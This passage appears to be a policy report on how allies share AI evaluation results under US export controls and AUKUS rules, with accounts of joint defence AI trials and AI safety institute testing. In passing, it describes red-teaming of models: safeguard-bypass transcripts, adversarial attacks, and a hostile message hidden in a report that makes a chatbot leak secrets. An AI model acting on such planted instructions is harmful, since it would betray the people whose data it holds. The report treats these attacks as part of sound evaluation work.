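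An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an American engineer explains controlled data to a British colleague in Virginia, US law treats the conversation as an export to Britain, known as a "deemed export". Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses, warned that a company could also make a deemed export if its foreign employees used a controlled AI model, even through another program.

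Advice can also need export approval. A commenter on the exemption asked the State Department about an American company that advises the Australian Department of Defence on classified intelligence electronics. The company would use only information Australia had supplied and would send no American hardware, software or data. The department replied that it regulates "defense services" partly to control how Americans use their expertise abroad, so classified advice of this kind would still need approval. An American evaluator who helped the Australian navy test a targeting algorithm might therefore be exporting a service, even if she brought no American software or data.

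The Commerce Department has a second set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations, for dual-use goods, software and technology. These rules are more likely than ITAR to matter for a civilian AI model, but the AUKUS reforms mainly concerned ITAR.

### How the AUKUS exemption works

In December 2023 Congress told the president to exempt Australia and Britain from most ITAR licensing once their own export controls were comparable to America's. In August 2024 the State Department certified that both countries met this condition, and the exemption (ITAR section 126.7) took effect on 1 September. The department revised it in December 2025.

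A checklist from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, starts with where the item is going, who is involved and what they are sending. The full conditions are in *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, the regulation's text on eCFR.

| Step | Condition | What it could mean for an AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Where | The activity is to or within the territory of Australia, Britain or the United States | Handing over technical data at a Network meeting in Seoul would not qualify |
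| Who | Every party is a US person registered with the State Department, a national government department or agency, or an Authorised User | A government AI institute could qualify; an unregistered developer could not |
| What | The item is not on the Excluded Technologies List | A test built around a missile might fail |
| Value | The transfer is below the thresholds for notifying Congress, and does not involve making significant military equipment abroad | Rarely a problem for a report |
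| Label | The exporter attaches a statement limiting where the item may go next | The recipient knows that a third country needs separate permission |

If a transfer meets all the conditions, the exporter certifies this itself and keeps a record. It doesn't need US government approval first. Classified transfers can also qualify, but they must still meet the security rules for classified material.

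The value condition may be out of date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), Congress has abolished the notification requirement for transfers under the exemption, but the condition was still in the regulation in June 2026.

The Authorised User Community is the group of British and Australian organisations that the governments have approved to use the exemption. American companies don't join it, because they only need to be registered with the State Department. A senior official of a British applicant must first complete an expression of interest, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2024). The ministry then vets the applicant with the State Department, particularly for the risk that goods might reach the wrong people. It gave priority to companies already approved under an older defence trade treaty,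 then to other established suppliers.

Every organisation that handles the exempted item has to be a member, including the logistics company. This could complicate AI testing, where a university or a small software firm may write part of the test. According to Airforce Technology, a British minister reported at one point that 98 British entities had joined and 171 were still going through approval, while Australia had 344 members. By December 2025 the two countries together had more than 700.

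The U.S. State Department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), confirmed that British and Australian national departments and agencies qualify without appearing on the list of users. UK AISI is part of a government department, so it could probably receive ITAR data without applying, but its contractors would have to apply.

Australia and Britain changed their rules to match. Australia passed two laws in 2024, the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act and the Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act, which brought its controls closer to America's and gave the other two countries reciprocal exemptions. Britain issued an open general licence for AUKUS, which lets registered users send many military and dual-use items to the partners without applying each time. Each country has its own list of exclusions, and the State Department expects that the three lists will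 never match perfectly. Anyone writing a joint report may have to check it against all three.

### The Excluded Technologies List

The list keeps items out of licence-free trade if the governments consider them too sensitive or have promised other countries to control them. It covers many missile technologies, classified electronic warfare countermeasures, classified cryptographic equipment, design and manufacturing know-how for crewed submarines, and classified techniques for making uncrewed underwater vehicles harder to detect. Several of these are close to Pillar II's subjects, which include hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare and undersea systems.

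AI has no category of its own on the Munitions List. It comes under control mainly through the system it is used in, such as classified software that analyses intercepted signals. In August 2024 the State Department dropped a proposed exclusion for source code that could have affected a lot of joint AI work.

Critics argued that the list excluded from the exemption the technologies Pillar II was meant to develop. Greenwalt and Corben, in *AUKUS enablers?* (2024), described the result as a free-trade zone that was "AUKUS by country, but not by technology". The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, estimated from the proposed rules that 30% of defence trade among the partners would remain outside the exemption. International commitments, mainly on missiles, accounted for 25 percentage points and national policy for the other five.

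They were partly concerned about what happens after a licence arrives. Under ITAR, an allied product that contains American parts or know-how can remain subject to American control, which exporters call the ITAR "taint". Even if more than 90% of a new system's components were exempt, one excluded American component could restrict where the whole system went. In an earlier study, the United States Studies Centre found signs that Australian companies were building "ITAR-free" radars, drones and software, or keeping their best technology to themselves.

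Officials reply that excluded items are still available under licence and that the list protects the partners' shared advantages. When a commenter objected that one entry on naval technology would disrupt both pillars, the State Department kept the entry, saying that critical technologies needed continued review. It added that exporters could get a fast licence or use another exemption, section 126.4, which covers some transfers under government agreements.

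The reply is reasonable as far as speed goes. The department reported taking an average of 16.6 days to process licence requests that the list barred from the exemption. But a quick licence doesn't remove the taint, and the average leaves out companies that never applied because they had designed out the American part. The critics also made their estimates before or around the time the department trimmed the list, and the controls are still changing. CM Trade Law (2026) reported that the State Department narrowed the Munitions List's coverage of certain uncrewed underwater vehicles in September 2026.

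### What happened to the licences

A fair test of the exemption would compare the number of American licences for Australia and Britain before and after September 2024. The final rule doesn't give those figures. The State Department said only that it expected far fewer applications.

Australia's figures are more useful, though they cover exports from Australia under its own law. North America's share of export permits fell from 28% in 2023–24 to 16% in 2024–25 and 14% in 2025–26, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026). The timing fits the new exemptions, but growth in permits for Europe and Asia would also lower North America's share. The share also rebounded to 20% in the last quarter of 2025–26.

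Companies still needed some permits. In 2025–26 Australia issued 213 permits for military-list exports to the United States and 120 for those to Britain. Some may have covered excluded items or recipients outside the user community.

Processing may have become faster as well. Australia assessed 83% of routine applications within 15 days in 2025–26, up from about 78% the year before. The share of sensitive or complex applications assessed within 35 days rose from 69% to 88%. However, the department classed 18% of applications as sensitive or complex, up from 5%, so it may have been including easier cases in that group. The figures also cover every destination, not just the AUKUS partners.

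Congress set two targets for deciding applications for American licences to export to Australia, Britain and Canada: 30 days for those connected with government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others. The 16.6-day average was well within both targets but still slow for an urgent warning.

### Why exporters kept applying

The clearest sign that companies had not been using the exemption fully is an exchange of letters between senior Australian and American officials on 18 February 2026. *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment*, a factsheet the Australian Department of Defence wrote with the Pentagon, described the letters that August. The officials expect companies to use an exemption where one is available and appropriate, "rather than defaulting to licence applications". The letters did not change the law, and they covered section 126.4 as well as the AUKUS exemption.

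Officials would have had little reason to write this if companies were already relying on the exemptions. The State Department's figures also suggest that companies were not yet doing so. Of the licence requests for Australia and Britain that the department checked, the Excluded Technologies List would have barred only about 18% from the exemption. Some of the other 82% must have failed a different condition, for example because the recipient had not yet joined the user community, but many of those exports could probably have gone ahead without a licence.

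Applying for a licence can be sensible even when a company could use the exemption, because a licence gives it a document to show an auditor, while the exemption leaves it responsible for its own judgement. A small supplier may not have a lawyer who can interpret the excluded list. The State Department also weakened the incentive to learn how to use the exemption by fast-tracking all licence applications for Australia and Britain from September 2024, even those that could have used the exemption. By the end of 2025 it had limited the fast track to exports that needed a licence.

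AI institutes could face the same caution if they relied on a general permission to share. A short list of worked examples, agreed with the licensing authorities, would help more than another statement encouraging people to share.

### Which rules would catch an AI finding?

No public ruling sets out how American export law applies to the parts of an AI evaluation. The table below applies the law's general definitions to those parts, so it shows likely, unofficial answers.

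| Material | Military rules (ITAR) | Dual-use rules | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report on a civilian model | Unlikely, unless it contains technical data about a military item | Possible if it explains how to make or use a controlled item | Fairly clear for scores, less so for technical annexes |
| Test suite | Possible if it simulates a particular weapon or classified system | Possible if it contains controlled hacking tools or chemical know-how | Depends on the contents |
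| Attack transcript | Possible if it reveals how to defeat a military system | Possible if it contains controlled technology for intrusion software | Unsettled for many AI attacks |
| Model weights | Possible if a developer trained the model specifically for a military system | Possible, but the government's position has changed repeatedly | Unsettled |
| Remote access to a model | Possible if access reveals technical data | Disputed since June 2026 | Unsettled |

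Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the export of some models' weights. In May the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). The department adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule.

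In June 2026 the department went further than the old rule by requiring a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, then lifted the requirement by the end of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identified two new legal claims in the order: that an AI model can itself be a controlled item, apart from its weights or source code, and that letting a foreigner use the model remotely is an export.

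The first claim is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of "technology", which is information required to develop, produce or use another item, because the order didn't identify that item. The definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before the word could have referred to today's AI chatbots.

The second claim conflicts with the department's own advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department doesn't already have it. A customer has also sued to challenge the order. The older position looks stronger, but an institute that tests American models from abroad can't safely rely on it.

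If a model is a controlled item, export controls could also cover documents about it. Dual-use "technology" includes information required to use a controlled item, so a transcript showing how to get past the model's safeguards might qualify. UK AISI could then need an American licence to send Canada a transcript it had produced in London. Nobody has publicly claimed this, and officials might reject it, but it follows fairly naturally from treating the model as controlled.

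The AUKUS exemption would not solve this, because it covers only ITAR. The Commerce Department loosened its rules for Australia and Britain in 2024, but it can still impose a new requirement through an order to a particular company. It normally sends such orders in a private letter, so allied officials have no public list to check. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could instead publish a control with technical thresholds. Evaluators would then at least know which models to ask about.

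Until then, an institute could ask the State Department before testing begins whether each kind of material belongs on the Munitions List. The department already has a procedure for deciding this. A developer and an institute could submit a sample report, a sample transcript and the test software together, then apply the rulings to later models that raise the same issues.

### Canada, New Zealand and the five-state problem

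Because Canada and New Zealand are outside AUKUS, an American company that contributes technical data to a report for all five TTCP members must meet three sets of conditions.

| Recipient | Unclassified technical data | Classified technical data |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | No licence if the transfer meets the conditions of section 126.7 | The same, with security rules on top |
| Canada | No licence for certain items sent to government bodies or registered persons | A licence, normally with fast processing, unless another exemption applies |
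| New Zealand | A licence, unless another exemption applies | A licence, unless another exemption applies |

Canada's exemption, section 126.5, is much older than the AUKUS one. In April 1999 the State Department removed several kinds of equipment from it after what the department described as unauthorised exports and re-exports. Canada agreed that October to tighten its controls, but the department did not significantly widen the exemption again until 2001, about two years after narrowing it.

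The Canadian exemption is also stricter about passing items on. A Canadian recipient needs the State Department's prior approval to transfer them to someone else, even inside Canada. If an American company sent technical data to a Canadian defence laboratory, the laboratory would need that approval before showing the data to the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

New Zealand has no exemption of its own. ITAR lets approved foreign employers share some unclassified items with employees who hold only New Zealand nationality. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) listed the conditions, which included a non-disclosure agreement. This could help a New Zealander working for a British contractor, but it would not let the contractor send the same items to the New Zealand Defence Force.

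Companies have asked the State Department to close these gaps. One proposed adding Canada to the AUKUS exemption, and another wanted an open licence for passing unclassified items to NATO and Five Eyes countries in support of AUKUS. The department declined both, and said the law that created the exemption did not include Canada, so fully including it would probably need an act of Congress.

Britain and Australia can't get around this by forwarding what they receive. Items made from American technical data sent under the exemption remain subject to ITAR, and sending them to a country outside AUKUS requires American authorisation. Britain may also require its own licence. The AUKUS licence that Britain issued wouldn't cover sending a report to Canada, even though the two governments agreed in October 2026 to share sensitive reporting on AI.

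Section 126.4 may offer a better route for TTCP, because it can cover cooperative defence agreements with any government. Lawyers would have to confirm whether a particular exchange under TTCP's memorandum qualifies. If it doesn't, the American contributor could apply for the licence for New Zealand when the panel approves the work, so that the application is processed while the research is under way.

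## Testing together instead of exchanging reports

Allies can avoid part of the release problem by running a test together. An Australian evaluator who watches an American test doesn't have to wait for a report. She can see whether the model finished a task or the scoring software made a mistake, and she can ask for another attempt on the spot.

Someone attending a joint test still needs permission, because disclosure rules and export controls apply to what she sees and hears. But officials can settle these permissions before the test starts, and the partners can often leave their most sensitive material at home. Defence scientists have much more experience of joint testing than AI evaluators do, although they publish few of their results.

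### What TTCP measured at Jervis Bay

In November 2018 TTCP held the final event of its Autonomy Strategic Challenge at Jervis Bay, on the coast south of Sydney. According to the UK government's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory participates in the latest unmanned systems*, scientists from the five countries wanted to know whether one person could control a mixed fleet of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines. In one scenario from the wider exercise, described by Australian Defence Magazine, a suspect fishing boat enters the bay and its crew throws weapons overboard during a chase. Underwater vehicles then find the weapons and identify them by their serial numbers.

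The design and results appear in a presentation by Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019), *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*. The scientists combined 22 components from 14 organisations into one control system called AIM, and all five countries contributed. In six live trials, an experienced operator ran the system while seven experts from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States watched and rated it. In seven simulated trials, the experts ran it themselves and had an hour to deal with 35 tasks.

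One operator managed 17 vehicles at once, six of them real. On average, operators completed more than 92% of the mission. They responded to intruders in about 100 seconds and answered their commander's questions with over 95% accuracy. Six of the seven experts thought the system could reduce the number of people needed, and all seven thought it could speed up responses. Their trust in it varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to the system's immaturity or the experts' limited understanding of it.

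These are the most detailed public figures from any of the defence trials discussed here, but they don't show how much AIM helped. The presentation includes no comparison with operators who did the same tasks without AIM, so the claim about needing fewer people is based on the experts' opinion. The scientists also listed weapon accuracy and a standard usability score as measures, but the presentation gives no results for either.

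TTCP has since run other trials. At one in New York in August 2019, a soldier used hand gestures and gaze direction to give orders to a scouting robot, according to the US Army's *Researchers join forces; experiment with latest technologies to support future military operations* (2019).

In 2023 TTCP returned to Jervis Bay for an AI Strategic Challenge. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that more than 150 defence scientists took part in five streams of experiments. One stream dealt with recognising objects using equipment close to the fighting, and another with adversarial AI, which covers attempts to fool or disrupt a model. Chris Shanahan, who directed the experiments, said the aim was to stress the AI and find its strengths and weaknesses. AI institutes do similar work. The department's account includes no scores or specific weaknesses, probably because a list of ways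 to defeat allied military AI would help an enemy.

### Swapping models in flight

In April 2023 the AUKUS partners held their first AI trial at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. About 70 people from government laboratories, armed forces and companies took part, according to EX2's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*. They used a swarm of AI-equipped drones and ground vehicles to detect and track military targets. Savage (2023), writing for the defence publisher Janes, listed a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle and an uncrewed Viking ground vehicle among the equipment.

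The partners exchanged AI models there and ran them on each other's drones, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). They also retrained models while the drones were in the air. If the enemy turns up with a kind of vehicle that a model has not learned to recognise, the team can update the model without waiting for the aircraft to land. AI institutes have not done either of these things publicly.

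The UK government's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) called both achievements world firsts. Even if they were, that shows only that the techniques worked at least once. To judge whether retraining was useful, a reader would need to know how many targets the model found before and after retraining, and how often it mistook something else for a target.

Britain and the United States had already built a common platform for sharing data and algorithms in an earlier partnership between their defence laboratories, according to ITPro's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech*. They tried a shared set of AI tools in both countries' exercises, and the US Air Force reported that the tools adapted to new data sources and locations. AI institutes that want to test together at short notice would probably need to do similar work in advance, because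 two teams with incompatible software can lose days before the first test.

The Upavon work continued under the name RAAIT (Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies). Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official, told Fox News that the partners could now use "any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms" across the three nations. Later trials took place at US Army exercises called Project Convergence. Inside Unmanned Systems reported the official view that these showed "significant progress" since Upavon, and Janes quoted Britain's defence laboratory on "significant improvements", but neither claim came with a figure. The laboratory also said the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", so it evidently didn't regard the trials as proof.

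### Attacking robots and listening for submarines

In late 2023 the three partners tested robotic vehicles in South Australia in a trial called TORVICE. American and British vehicles stood in for mobile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles and, though unarmed, carried out missions that included long-range strikes. The partners subjected them to electronic warfare to find and fix their vulnerabilities, according to IR-IA's *AUKUS conducts trials for advanced AI-controlled robotic vehicles*. Brooke-Holland's House of Commons Library briefing *AUKUS pillar 2* (2024) described the purpose as testing how autonomous vehicles behave under attack.

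TORVICE is a useful precedent because the partners were looking for failures. If British scientists had tested their vehicle alone and sent Washington a report, the Americans would have learned only about the attacks the British had thought of. Because both countries' vehicles were on the same range, each team could see whether an attack that stopped one also stopped the other. The public accounts don't mention which attacks succeeded.

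The partners have also shared algorithms for finding submarines. In December 2023 the UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023) announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. The partners applied AI to data from all three countries' sonobuoys on the P-8A, which all three fly. The July 2025 exercise on an Australian P-8 shows that the work went beyond a single demonstration.

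Algorithms that analyze sonobuoy data would be easy to score. The partners could drop buoys near a submarine whose position they already knew, then count how often each algorithm found it and how often it raised a false alarm. They may well have done so, but the British announcement gives no performance figures. Its promise of "timely high-volume data analysis" could mean that the algorithms found more submarines or only that they processed the recordings faster.

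### Maritime Big Play in October 2026

The largest recent test was Maritime Big Play Pacific, which the US Navy scheduled for 5 to 25 October 2026 off Southern California. Australia, Britain and the United States brought more than 40 government and industry technologies, according to The Vanguard USA. They wanted to see whether a common control system could direct uncrewed craft from all three countries, and whether those craft could share data and work alongside crewed warships.

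The Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* listed four strands: anti-submarine warfare, lethality, resupply under threat, and warfare on or near the seabed. Britain led the first and supplied 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two targets for the submarine hunters, which came from six companies.

Officials made large claims for the event. The American lead, Gerry Tighe, said the organisers had "removed the technical barriers" to using the new systems in real operations. British officials used the event to announce that the UK would lead part of Pillar II's signature project. But the Navy had not identified the technologies or said how many vessels were involved, and its announcement gave no date for sharing results.

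The partners could support Tighe's claim without revealing what any sensor can detect. They could publish how many of the 40 technologies connected to the common control system, how long each took to connect, and how many needed an engineer's help during the exercise. The 2018 TTCP team published figures of roughly this kind, including the number of components it had integrated, and publishing them doesn't seem to have caused any harm.

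### How the AI institutes have tested together

The British and American institutes began by testing two models before their release in late 2024, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, including some private ones, and they published their findings together.

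Using separate tasks let both institutes keep their questions private, but it made their scores hard to compare. If one institute's hacking tasks are harder than the other's, the same model will score lower there even if neither institute made a mistake.

The Network's joint exercises dealt with this by having several institutes run the same test. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Testers from Singapore, Britain and the United States tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text.

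The second exercise, in early 2025, was the ten-language test mentioned earlier. Members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break the safeguards. A language model and human reviewers both marked the answers, and they did not always agree. A model could therefore appear safer in one language than in another partly because the automated marker was less accurate in that language.

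In July 2025 the members moved on to testing agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and Britain led tests of hacking. The members used public benchmarks and both open and closed models, and focused on how to run the tests rather than on ranking the models. This was sensible because an agent's score can depend heavily on the tester's token limit and software, as with Mythos Preview, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of a run.

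The two institutes also found a lighter way to work together. In April 2025 the American institute became a co-judge of a British contest in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave, according to an announcement by Gray Swan (2025), the AI security company involved. Judging together helps prepare the institutes to share findings, since they can't compare numbers of "successful attacks" until they agree on what counts as one.

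Governments have promised little joint testing since then. Britain and Canada have agreed only to explore it, according to the Cabinet Office. The Network has mainly produced written guidance this year.

### Why two institutes get different scores

Joint testing is particularly useful when two institutes disagree, because they can compare results task by task. If both run the same 60 tasks on the same model, one might record 33 successes (55%) and the other 24 (40%). From these totals alone, they could calculate only that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven if their methods were equally good at drawing out the model's ability, so they would probably not investigate further.

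Now they compare the individual tasks and find that they agree on 47 of the 60. Of the other 13, the model succeeded only for the first institute on 11 and only for the second on two. If chance alone decided which institute got the success, each of the 13 would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 is:

2 × (1 + 13 + 78) ÷ 2¹³ ≈ 2.2%

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which none, one or two of the 13 could go to the second institute. This is much better evidence of a real difference in method, and it comes from the same runs. The institutes also have a list of 11 tasks to examine. They might find that the second institute used a lower token limit, a different agent program or a stricter marker.

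The two institutes can get this far by exchanging only a list of task numbers with a pass or fail beside each, without any transcripts. If the tasks are secret, both institutes must already have them, or one must run the test for both. Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, because if the second institute's token limit was too low, its 40% underestimates what the model can do.

Two teams that plan a test together may make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong result. To guard against this, they could design and run part of the test separately and compare notes only after both have recorded their scores.

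### What the partners shared and what they kept

| Joint test | What the partners shared | Whose machines they used | What each could keep to itself | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTCP at Jervis Bay, 2018 | Software components, vehicles and expert ratings | One joint control system | Details of each country's components | Design, measures and many results |
| Upavon, 2023 | AI models, some of which they retrained in flight | Each other's drones | Not disclosed | Claims of world firsts |
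| TORVICE, 2023 | Vehicles and a test range | American and British vehicles in Australia | Not disclosed | The purpose and general design |
| P-8A work, from 2023 | Algorithms and sonobuoy data | Partners' patrol aircraft | Not disclosed | A statement that it worked |
| Maritime Big Play, 2026 | More than 40 technologies and common control systems | All three countries' fleets | Not disclosed | Aims, strands and some equipment numbers |
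| US–UK pre-release tests, 2024 | Findings | Each institute's own test systems, with access from the developer | Private test questions | Scores and general methods |
| Network exercises, 2024–25 | Test questions, translations, methods and scores | Each institute's own test systems | Very little, since the tests were largely public | Methods and results |

The defence partners share more sensitive material than the AI institutes do and publish less about it. At Upavon they exchanged working models, which an AI institute could do with a commercial model only if the developer agreed. The AI institutes have mostly shared material that anyone could download. This makes their joint work easy to check, but it gives little evidence of whether they could jointly test a secret model with dangerous questions.

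This is partly because defence ministries own much of what they bring to a trial. They were also testing a few specific systems, so each country could see what it was getting in return. By contrast, an institute that lends its best test of AI hacking ability to nine others may get nothing comparable back.

### Testing without handing over the questions or the model

Two allies may want a joint result when one has secret test questions and the other has access to a secret model. The simplest way to get one is a sequestered test, in which a trusted host keeps the questions on a closed system and neither side can copy them.

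The NIST programme launched in July 2026 scores every model with the same measures and tells developers how theirs compare with others, according to MeriTalk. Any organisation or individual that accepts the rules can take part, so the programme isn't designed for classified questions, but allied governments could copy its structure.

The allied governments would first have to agree on a host. Most American companies accept that NIST sees both the questions and the models, but a foreign government whose questions are based on its own intelligence might not. Each of the main alternatives protects one side better than the other.

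| Method | Who can see what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sequestered server | The host sees the questions and holds the model | Both sides must trust the host |
| Remote access to the model | The tester keeps the weights out of reach, but the model's operator receives every question | The operator could keep the questions |
| Secure enclave | In principle, neither side sees the other's material | Hardware flaws, and difficulty with very large models |
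| Visiting evaluators | Visitors see what the host shows them and take nothing away | Slow, and hard to repeat |

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer chip. Software running there can decrypt the questions and the model, run the test and send out only the score, while the computer's owner can't read the questions or the model. The chip also produces a signed record of which program ran, so both sides can check that nobody altered the program. They still have to trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. A leading model also needs many chips, which makes the system harder to secure. Mathematical methods can compute on encrypted data without special hardware, but they are still far too slow for a long test of a frontier model.

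Each score returned from a test reveals some information about it, even if the questions stay completely secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a 100-question test, and each version would get half the questions right in the long run. Chance alone moves each score by about five percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%. The developer could choose that version in good faith and report a nine-point improvement that doesn't exist. The host can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions and keeping some questions for a single final run.

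Agents are a harder case because an evaluator who wants to know why an agent failed to take over a simulated network has to read what it tried, and that record reveals both the network's design and the model's methods. If the host returns only "failed at step 18", it protects both sides, but the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or the simulation was faulty. A host with staff from both countries could investigate and report whether the test was sound without releasing the record.

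The partners can also use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Before the test, one side sends the fingerprint of its questions and the other sends the fingerprint of its model. If a dispute arises later, they can show an agreed inspector that the files are the originals. The fingerprints would have immediately shown which checkpoint of Mythos Preview a given score belonged to, though not whether the questions were any good.

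For two institutes that trust each other, visiting evaluators are probably the best place to start, because they need no new technology and can ask questions during the test.

### Is the system fit for use, or is the model dangerous?

On 22 September 2026 Britain announced a new AI and autonomy partnership between the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised faster delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities" and better protection for infrastructure, "from sea lanes to air space". The British taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*.

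The partnership may lead to a lot of joint testing, but so far there is little to assess. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted that the government had not published a detailed timetable, a budget or a list of projects.

The partnership is also distinct from cooperation on AI safety. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters story, mentioned it alongside UK AISI's work on frontier models, but the two involve different kinds of test. The taskforce needs to know whether a system will do its job, such as spotting a hostile drone near an airport, while UK AISI needs to know whether a commercial model could help someone do harm, including in ways its developer never intended.

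A success rate that is acceptable in a mission trial can be too low for a safeguard. The operators at Jervis Bay completed more than 92% of their mission, which may be enough if a human can handle the rest. But a safeguard that blocked 92% of attacks would be weak, because an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 81% chance of getting through at least once.

The testers' incentives differ too. A team demonstrating its own drone to ministers wants it to succeed and has every reason to choose conditions that suit it. Evaluators looking for danger have to push a model as hard as a determined attacker would, and a low score may only mean that they didn't push hard enough. TORVICE and the adversarial stream of TTCP's AI challenge come closest to this kind of test, so AI institutes have more to learn from them than from the larger demonstrations.

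Armed forces sometimes need both. If the taskforce wanted to put a commercial chatbot in a military headquarters, it would have to test whether the chatbot summarised reports accurately and whether a hostile message hidden in a report could make it leak secrets. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argued for more caution as the government expands its military use of AI. One practical step would be to invite evaluators from UK AISI and its American counterpart to attack the partnership's systems during joint trials. They would bring experience of breaking commercial models, and the defence scientists could show them how to run a test with an ally's equipment on the same range.

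## When the government with the models withholds them

Allies can test a model together, or trade reports on it, only if one of them has access to it. American companies build most of the leading models, so the US government can cut off an ally's testers even when the developer is willing to work with them. In June 2026, it blocked all foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. In September, according to press reports, it asked developers to make British testers wait until American ones had finished.

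### The June block

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else. The preview is voluntary, and other "trusted partners" see the models afterwards, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. UK AISI, the US government and private testers had tried to break those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

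On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

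Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials demand a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to restrict all foreigners, including those from allied countries.

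Officials said little about what prompted the order. Lutnick warned that the models could be diverted to hostile military intelligence (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters, via iTnews). Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence and considered the problem minor. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, Fox Business, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness. The government and Anthropic had already fallen out because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Britain probably had no part in the dispute.

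The British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption from the block, but a source close to the president told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The quotation comes from one unnamed person, but it fits what happened next. When Lutnick exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, Anthropic described the organisations approved to use Mythos 5 as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure.

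The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then, officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### American tests first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved American organisations. It was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

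Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this but had no confirmation, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's account of a Financial Times report. In August the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

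A British official who also asked not to be named confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The British government said publicly that the institute was still working closely with Washington and both companies, and that "no country can tackle" the risks of AI "alone" (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

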